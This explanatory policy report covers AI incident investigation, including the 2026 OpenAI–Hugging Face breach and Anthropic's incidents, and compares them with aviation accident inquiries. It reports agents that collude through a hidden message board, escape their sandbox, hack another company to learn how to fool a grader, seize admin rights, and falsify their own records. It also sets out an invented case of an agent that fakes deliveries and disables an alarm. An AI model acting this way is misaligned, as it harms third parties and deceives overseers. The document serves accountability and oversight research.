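These cases are too few to prove what makes an investigator effective, but subpoena power did not reliably go with cooperation in them. Microsoft answered questions from an investigator that had no subpoena power, while Transocean fought subpoenas for years. The companies' incentives probably mattered more. Microsoft needed to keep its customers' trust, whereas Transocean faced enormous legal claims and had good reason to limit what it revealed. Subpoena power is still worth having when an investigator faces a company in Transocean's position.

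The safe space is designed to protect witnesses, such as an engineer deciding whether to mention a warning she ignored. This is a separate problem from obtaining documents, whose release a company's lawyers may control. The safe space's record is still too short to show how much more witnesses tell investigators under its protection.

Results depended more on who received the recommendation than on the investigator's legal powers. Microsoft, BP and Uber could make changes themselves and were under intense public pressure to do so. Recommendations that needed a new federal rule often stalled, even when the investigator had strong legal powers. An AI investigator could therefore expect the quickest results from a developer that the public is already watching, and much slower results when it asks a regulator to bind the whole industry.

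## How was the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach investigated?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the internet. Instead, they found ways to communicate, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack for about a week.

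### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. Later that month, an internal team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test and an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

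On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline, saved its storage and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. They resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see why communication between agents mattered.

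The agents had already broken a safety limit by early July, so OpenAI had an incident to investigate before it restarted the tests. Its position resembled the FAA's before the Washington collision, when the agency had the evidence but nobody with authority acted on it.

The main attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about other agent activity, inside OpenAI's systems, led its staff to a collection of stolen credentials. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The companies realized they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

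OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack. A smaller victim might have had nothing to compare.

### Who investigated?

Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on July 29. It contained code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report was almost all text (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face could document what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning.

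Within days, OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. In July it promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The advisers included the security company CrowdStrike, which helped check the main findings. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so this was a first-party investigation, even though much of the expertise came from outside.

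For the independent part of the investigation, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved.

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general said they might look into it, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The outlet also mentions a probe by Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. The written evidence of METR's president, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), covers the breach and similar patterns across the industry.

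Attorneys general and senators can demand records that METR could only request. But attorneys general mainly look for broken laws, and a Senate hearing lasts a few hours. In an article summarized by Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

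### The terms of the METR inquiry

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

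The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. OpenAI did not pay them, but METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

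OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The inquiry had seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
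- Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the question about the test. The question was worth asking because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks had a strong reason to cheat.

The agreement excluded the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into anyone's systems, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. They also could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Leaving out training matters because, according to researchers who spoke to Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents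 improve.

The July 13 end date left out another serious event. On July 19, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next model. OpenAI chose July 13 because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That is a reasonable boundary for a study of the attack, but it meant METR did not examine the activity that finally set off OpenAI's alarm.

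OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI had revealed the message board at a security conference on August 5. Wijk and colleagues showed what the agents using it were trying to do. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

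The most useful finding was why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they thought it might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answer to any task, using a method they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. The agents thought an automated grader might read their records, detect the cheating and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

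OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so nobody was enforcing the rule that the agents broke into another company to get around.

If the agents' only aim had been to get the answers, storing them more securely might have prevented the attack. But if an agent will go this far to hide its cheating, a stricter grader could give it more reason to hide, unless the developer also monitors it during the test.

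The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Most of the concealment was aimed at the grader, and attempts to deceive people seemed rare. Even so, aviation's confidential reporting depends on someone coming forward, and when the investigators searched the transcripts, they found no agent among some 1,200 that had tried to warn a human. Between three and six had briefly considered it.

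### Were the records complete?

Wijk and colleagues had a good way to check whether their set of transcripts was complete, because they also had the message board. They could pick a message at random and see whether they had the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

By the end of their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in the transcripts. That is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48% because the sample was so small. OpenAI repeated this with about 300 messages and matched 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

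OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators found the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, so they could be 95% confident that agents outside their collection had written less than about 5% of the messages. Some transcripts still had gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

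If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, it would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators would also have missed the falsified records, which they discovered on the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but they had no right to return.

### Falsified records

Some agents tried to edit the records of their own actions, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained a false record of something the agent had done. The examples investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognize. Investigators found no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite the earlier part of its record.

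They could not rule out better forgeries, since a good forgery would be hard to see. They were confident mainly because they found no attempts of intermediate skill, which they would have expected if better forgeries existed. This is sensible, but it assumes that the agents would have left those attempts in view.

Agents could also have altered the message board's contents, since they had enough control of the system to do so by July 19 and OpenAI did not copy the contents until July 20. The investigators thought this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it. Investigators would have more reliable evidence if developers copied each log entry, as it was written, to a system that agents could not reach.

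OpenAI also had to contain the agents before outsiders arrived. After saving some of the evidence, it wiped compromised machines, started to rebuild the affected systems and locked away the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. These were good safety decisions, but the investigators could not rerun that model with one condition changed, such as removing the impossible tasks, to see whether it would still cheat.

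### A suspect helps with the analysis

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the breach had run on the same model. The model's analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

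The investigators caught several errors in the analysis. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model doing the analysis also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behavior sound too serious.

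The model's searches also missed important evidence. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them missed the ones from the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

The NTSB includes rivals in its investigations. AI investigators could do something similar by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model. OpenAI would have good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but a model with public weights could avoid that problem because it can run on OpenAI's own computers.

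### How does this compare with an NTSB investigation?

The Washington collision and the Hugging Face breach were very different events, but they show clearly what a legal mandate adds.

| Feature | NTSB, Washington collision | METR and Redwood, Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the inquiry | Federal law required it | OpenAI invited it |
| Scope | All causes, including decisions by managers and the regulator | Seven questions about the agents and the test |
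| Preservation of evidence | A legal duty | OpenAI decided what to preserve |
| Access to evidence | Subpoena power, plus help from the parties | Requests to OpenAI |
| People | 13 groups of specialists | Three investigators |
| Time from start to report | Almost 13 months | Four weeks |
| Company's control over the text | No vote on the conclusions | Could redact non-public information |
| Published evidence | A docket of more than 19,000 pages | A 91-page report with selected quotations |
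| Recommendations | 50 | None on OpenAI's remedies, which were out of scope |

The METR inquiry was much faster, and its investigators knew enough about AI agents to begin work the day they reached the agreement. A new government agency would struggle to match that.

The inquiry's greatest weakness was that it explained the agents' conduct but not the company's. An investigator with the NTSB's mandate would have asked why staff let the test continue on June 27 and who decided it was safe to resume on July 7. The investigator would also have interviewed those people and checked what their managers had told them about the message board. They may have had good reasons for their decisions, but no outsider has published an account of those reasons.

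OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture, but found the METR report far more revealing. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

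The two reports are not checks on each other either. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

### Should OpenAI have set the terms?

Arnold and Llerena object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel evidence and bring in experts such as METR. On this view, even a good METR report would not solve the problem, because the next developer could refuse to let anyone in.

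Wijk and colleagues think the inquiry set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts of its agents' private reasoning before it had finished its own investigation, and its staff answered questions during a very busy month. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. If that is right, it was better to hold a limited inquiry in August than to wait for a law that provided for a perfect one.

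The investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have to worry that a critical report will keep them from investigating the next crash.

Both sides have a good case, and they are mostly answering different questions. The inquiry was better than having only OpenAI's account, because it corrected the public understanding of why the agents attacked. But it would be misleading to cite it as evidence that outsiders have examined OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

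### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed the first three of the four cases in which Claude models had got into other organizations' systems, and urged other developers to check their own records.

One important difference from the OpenAI case is that, according to Anthropic, Claude had been wrongly told it was in a simulation with no internet access. An investigator would therefore have to establish whether each model believed this, and what it did when evidence contradicted it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

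In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The terms look much better than those at OpenAI. Anthropic promised wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks instead of a few days, and the two sides can agree to extend it. With more time, METR could check more of its analysis by hand, and the wider range of transcripts should help it see whether the four incidents were part of a pattern.

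METR still needed Anthropic's permission to begin the investigation and would need permission again to extend it. If the eight weeks started when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended on November 4. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings, and neither organization seems to have said publicly whether the investigation has finished.

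## How would an accident investigation body for AI work?

Most current proposals for investigating AI incidents date from the weeks and months after the Hugging Face breach. Some rely on developers to give investigators access voluntarily, while others would have Congress give an investigator the power to gain access without the developer's consent.

### What would investigators ask?

On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log every case where an agent clearly violates its developer's or users' intentions, and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

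One group of questions concerns the scope and character of the misbehavior. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards on. They would follow the agent's reasoning through the incident, check whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and ask whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances. The August inquiry at OpenAI answered many of these questions.

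The other group of questions concerns root causes in training: whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. OpenAI's terms ruled out investigating nearly all of these questions.

METR says investigators would need to do the following:

- Run every model that took part, to see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations.
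- Read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events.
- Interview staff.
- Search the training data with a language model that answers a set question about each item, for example to count how often similar incidents happened in training.
- For the most thorough investigations, retrain a model without the suspect data and see what changes. Researchers call this an ablation.

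A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to give the public the basic facts sooner. In written testimony to the Senate in September, METR's president also discussed how to better anticipate such incidents.

Nearly all of METR's questions are about the model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that investigators who study the model's behavior instead of its design environment and managers' decisions risk giving the company a defense. They have a point, because METR's list covers which safeguards were on but not who let a test continue after a warning. An investigation body should add a third group of questions about managers' decisions. It would still need the other two groups, because replacing a manager doesn't correct a fault in training.

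### What counts as evidence?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training data or the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a hostile web page or more access than the job needs. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The framework draws on a four-level aviation scheme, in which two levels concern organizations and supervisors. The AI version has no separate category for managers, a gap it shares with METR's list.

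A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why investigators need private records. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make this AI assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognize the email's instructions as hostile or recognized them as hostile and followed them anyway. Those faults would need different fixes, and the assistant's logs and written reasoning could help investigators determine which one occurred.

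*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, to keep three sorts of record:

| Record | What it includes | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, its written reasoning, and the times | What the agent knew and did, and which part failed |
| System documentation and access | The exact version and settings, training methods, changes since the last version, and a way to run the model again | Whether a recent change caused the fault, and whether it recurs |
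| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, its state before and after, and any errors | Whether the agent had too much access or a tool misled it |

The first report of an incident could leave out personal data, but investigators could ask for the complete logs later.

Developers keep some records only briefly. When the framework came out, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Under the framework, developers could set a limited default period, but would extend it after an incident or where agents do riskier work, such as handling money. A limited period protects privacy, but 30 days is short. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents about seven months after it happened, which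 was possible only because it still had the test transcripts.

Agents may also tamper with the records, as some did during the breach. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure. An investigator would need a copy of the logs that no agent can edit, and a saved copy of the model. Investigators in the August inquiry could not rerun the main model, and those in the next inquiry would have the same problem if a preservation rule covered only documents.

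### Who would have the power to investigate?

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, published seven recommendations in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* is mainly about existing reporting rules, which did not guarantee an independent investigation of the breach in either California or the EU. It recommends that policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
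2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Make it possible to tell more reliably whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data frontier developers have to preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

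The second recommendation would probably have mattered most in 2026, because the breach began in an internal test. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had already called for mandatory reporting and compared frontier AI to nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, but it covered only incidents after deployment.

Arnold and Llerena's proposed federal agency could compel documents and testimony, and its own staff would examine AI systems with help from outside experts. In the article that Common Dreams quotes at length, they also propose limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority over others. By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission,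 a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general had opened inquiries into the breach. Giving one agency priority would help because a developer that has to answer all of them may well leave the answers to its lawyers.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' failures of oversight. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Nathaniel Moran's office, describes a bill by Moran, a Republican, with two Democratic cosponsors. The bill would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and the developers of those models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety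 incidents to the department.

In November lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta reports that they also want safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology companies and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. To give the new board the subpoena power, budget and job security that the earlier cyber board lacked, Congress would have to write them into the law.

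| Issue | What AI proposals would do | Closest aviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | METR: the most serious incidents that companies log. GovAI: incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Arnold and Llerena: clear triggers in law | Every civil aviation accident |
| Powers | METR: broad access to models, data and staff. Arnold and Llerena: power to compel documents and testimony. Moran's bill: subpoenas and fines | Subpoenas, but no fines |
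| Evidence preservation | GovAI: rules that specify which data to keep | Airlines must preserve wreckage, recorders and records |
| Near misses | GovAI: mandatory reports, with independent investigation of the serious ones | Mandatory notice of some serious incidents; voluntary reports to NASA |
| Safe harbor | GovAI: a pilot scheme. Moran's bill: protection for material created only to prepare a report | Limited immunity for people who report to NASA |
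| Publication | Arnold and Llerena: legal protection for some confidential information. GovAI: lessons for the whole industry | A full report and a public docket |
| Follow-up | METR: a check that the planned fixes address the root causes. GovAI: a check that developers make them | The Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days |

GovAI's proposal and the Arnold–Llerena plan complement each other well, since GovAI's mostly covers what information developers must report and keep, and the Arnold–Llerena plan mostly covers who can request it.

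White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, reports that some members of Congress indicated at a hearing on December 2 that current legislation may already provide the right tools. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Republicans complained that federal agencies don't enforce existing laws, while Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Better enforcement might well punish a careless developer, but a prosecutor who finds no crime can close the case without explaining what went wrong, so the next developer may make the same mistake.

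### How far should a safe harbor go?

A safe harbor legally protects those who report an incident promptly and candidly. Without one, a developer's lawyers have good reason to keep the first report short and vague, because a plaintiff might later use it in court.

Moran's bill offers narrow legal protection to developers that report. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the bill would keep material created only to prepare a report out of civil, criminal and administrative cases against the developer. Courts could presumably still use the original logs, because the developer did not create them for the report. The bill also sets penalties of up to $2 million per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If late reporting counts as a continuing violation, a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million.

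IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested protecting companies from any legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith.

A safe harbor could go too far if it gave developers immunity for the conduct behind an accident they report. A developer that had ignored a known danger for months could then file a report on the day of the accident and escape prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw a model or reform the company.

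The narrow version therefore looks better, because it protects candid reporting without excusing the conduct reported, much as aviation's immunity excludes accidents and crimes. A different weakness of Moran's bill is that the Commerce Department would both receive the reports and impose the fines. Companies may be as reluctant as pilots were to report mistakes to an agency that can punish them. A separate investigation body could receive the reports instead. The safe harbor should also cover individual employees, who often know about a problem before the company has decided what to say.

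### An incident from day 1 to the last recommendation

Suppose Congress has set up a board with the powers that Arnold and Llerena want and the rules that GovAI recommends. The following incident is invented, including its numbers. A blood service uses an AI agent to book couriers and record deliveries to 30 hospitals. One night a hospital runs out of O-negative blood during an operation. The agent's records show a delivery that afternoon, but no courier collected the blood. A neighboring hospital lends some, which arrives after a 40-minute delay, and the patient recovers fully.

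On day 1 the blood service goes back to booking couriers by phone. Its staff find that the agent marked the delivery as complete and turned off the alert that would have warned the hospital. They tell the developer, and both notify the board. The board opens an investigation because the agent falsified a record and disabled an alarm, and the patient could have died. It orders the blood service, the developer and the maker of the booking software to stop deleting logs. The developer must also save an exact copy of the model and its settings before changing anything.

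By day 10 the investigators have read the transcript. The agent had found that no courier was available, and its instructions required it to keep late deliveries below 2%. The board publishes a short account of the facts and urgently recommends that every customer remove the agent's permission to change alerts.

A team of six, including two outside AI researchers and someone who has run a blood bank, then spends three months investigating the causes. They check 60,000 delivery records and find 41 more false ones, which nobody had noticed because the blood arrived later the same day. They also run the saved model through 100 simulated shifts with too few couriers, and it falsifies a record in 30 of them. Without the 2% target, it does so in 10 out of 100.

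The investigators find exercises in the training data where an automated grader gave full marks for tasks that the model had marked as complete but not done. The developer retrains a copy of the model without those exercises, and the copy falsifies a record in 12 out of 100 shifts.

An engineer tells the investigators that she reported the faulty grader in the spring and that her manager put off the repair until after the release. The law protects her statement, so the board can't show it to her employer. But she also filed an ordinary repair request at the time, which the board obtains by subpoena and can publish.

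In month 6 the companies comment on a draft. They can correct facts but have no vote. The board publishes the final report in month 8 and lists four causes: the training exercises, the 2% target, the permission to change alerts, and the postponed repair. It makes three recommendations to the developer, one to the blood service and one to the health regulator. Each recipient has 90 days to accept or to refuse with reasons.

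The developer accepts all three recommendations and says in month 11 that it has carried them out. To check this, the board's investigators run the newest model through 1,000 simulated shifts. They find no false records and close the developer's recommendations. The blood service had dropped its target months before. The regulator takes until month 26 to change its rules for hospital software, and the board then closes the last recommendation.

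### Can anyone find a cause inside a neural network?

An investigator can trace a mechanical failure to a cracked bolt, but a model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the few that caused a deceptive answer. Even developers struggle to explain their models' failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a version of GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that flattered its users. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

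Investigators can often test a cause without reading the network, though, as the blood-service team did. Let *p* be the rate of false records with the suspect training exercises and *q* the rate without them. If the simulated shifts resemble the real one, the chance that this particular false record would not have happened without the exercises is at least

(*p* − *q*)/*p*.

With *p* at 30% and *q* at 12%, the formula gives 60%. For the 2% target, it gives at least 67%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because some false records needed both causes. Both are rough because, with only 100 shifts each, the 18-point difference between the original and the retrained copy has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 29 points.

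Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be very expensive, so investigators would usually have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, which might behave differently. The model might also detect that it was in a simulation. Like other investigators, the board would sometimes have to publish a probable cause while acknowledging considerable doubt.

Some investigations would find that the model was not misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. In the blood-service case, somebody had to read the transcript to rule out the possibility that the agent believed a courier was on the way.

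Investigators can also prevent a repeat without settling every question about training. For example, an agent without permission to change alerts can't turn one off, regardless of why it would try.

### Could the board publish what it found?

Developers already prefer to keep a lot private. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's study of its research speed. After the breach, Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the incident's logs. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside inquiry. Even if investigators had the legal power to obtain evidence, someone would still have to decide what to make public, and some of the evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable.

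The most important change would be to let the board decide what to remove from its reports, after hearing the developer's objections. It could open every report by stating what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it, as Wijk and colleagues did in August. The public could get the causes and recommendations, while other developers could get the technical details they need to check their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise calls for getting actionable information to the right people in time in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

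This would still be less open than aviation accident investigation. Outsiders could not check the board's reasoning against a full public docket, so it would help if a second team with full access tested the board's main conclusions before publication.

### Would there be too many incidents?

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as events that cause harm. The ratio may be quite different for AI, but if it held and frontier models caused 20 harmful events a year, there would be 6,000 near misses, or about 23 every working day. The August inquiry put three people on OpenAI's premises for six days. To give every near miss that much time on site, the board would need about 450 full-time investigators, more than the NTSB's entire staff.

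No accident investigator fully investigates every near miss. AI developers could log all near misses and report the serious ones to the board, which would choose a few for full investigation. Twenty investigations a year on the scale of the blood-service case would need about 33 people.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) has two scales, one for overstepping the task and one for avoiding detection, that could help the board choose which incidents to investigate. The board would also need a third scale for how much harm could have followed, since an unintended error at a power station may matter more than elaborate deception about a homework assignment.

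Sorting reports can also go wrong. FAA reviewers, for example, checked close encounters between aircraft near Washington for broken rules and missed the danger. The board should closely review a random sample of the cases it ranked low. It should also read the low-ranked reports together, because 50 small incidents with the same cause may justify an investigation even if none of them would alone.

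### Open models and small deployers

Moran's bill would cover the developers of designated models, and GovAI's advice on preserving data is for frontier developers. Neither fits an incident involving an agent built on an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The model's original developer has no logs, may be in another country and may not know about the incident. The business that ran the agent may be a dental practice with no technical staff.

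Investigators could run an open model themselves without anyone's permission, but they would still need the logs, the instructions and any changes the user had made to the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* puts duties on deployers as well as developers for this reason. A small business might only have to keep the logs its software produces, delete nothing after an incident, and call a telephone number. Software suppliers could make the logging automatic.

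An investigator also has to know whose agent it was. Even OpenAI, with a large security team and all the records, was slow to recognize its own agents' attack. If the agent had been an open model on a rented server, the victim might never have found out whose it was. This is why GovAI's call for more reliable attribution matters. Cloud companies could help by recording which customer ran which model, though these records wouldn't cover someone running a model on hardware at home.

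A board would probably investigate incidents with open models less often and less completely. It should still investigate the largest developers, since they run the most capable models and hold the best records. Its annual figures should include the number of reports it could not trace to anyone, so that readers do not mistake a fall in known incidents for an improvement in safety.

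## What does the law require of AI developers and their auditors?

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires frontier developers to have their safety practices audited. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU also has rules on outside testing and incident reports. The other measures are voluntary promises or bills that could still change or fail.

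### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill (SB) 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to put safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits.

The strictest duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the law applies even if only part of the work takes place in Illinois.

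From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. From the same date, the developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has met these duties. A company that passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply.

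Developers set their own thresholds, and the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the power to carry it out. That assessment may well reveal more than the verdict on compliance.

The act bars an auditor from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, with which it has a joint business group. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch to another the next year. Gujarat's factories had the same freedom before the experiment there, and their auditors routinely reported false readings.

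The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. The act does not expressly entitle her to interview staff or test a model. She could argue that she needs to do both, but the developer would have some legal basis for limiting the audit to documents.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes. Surprisingly, even the attorney general, who enforces the law, has a right to see only the redacted report.

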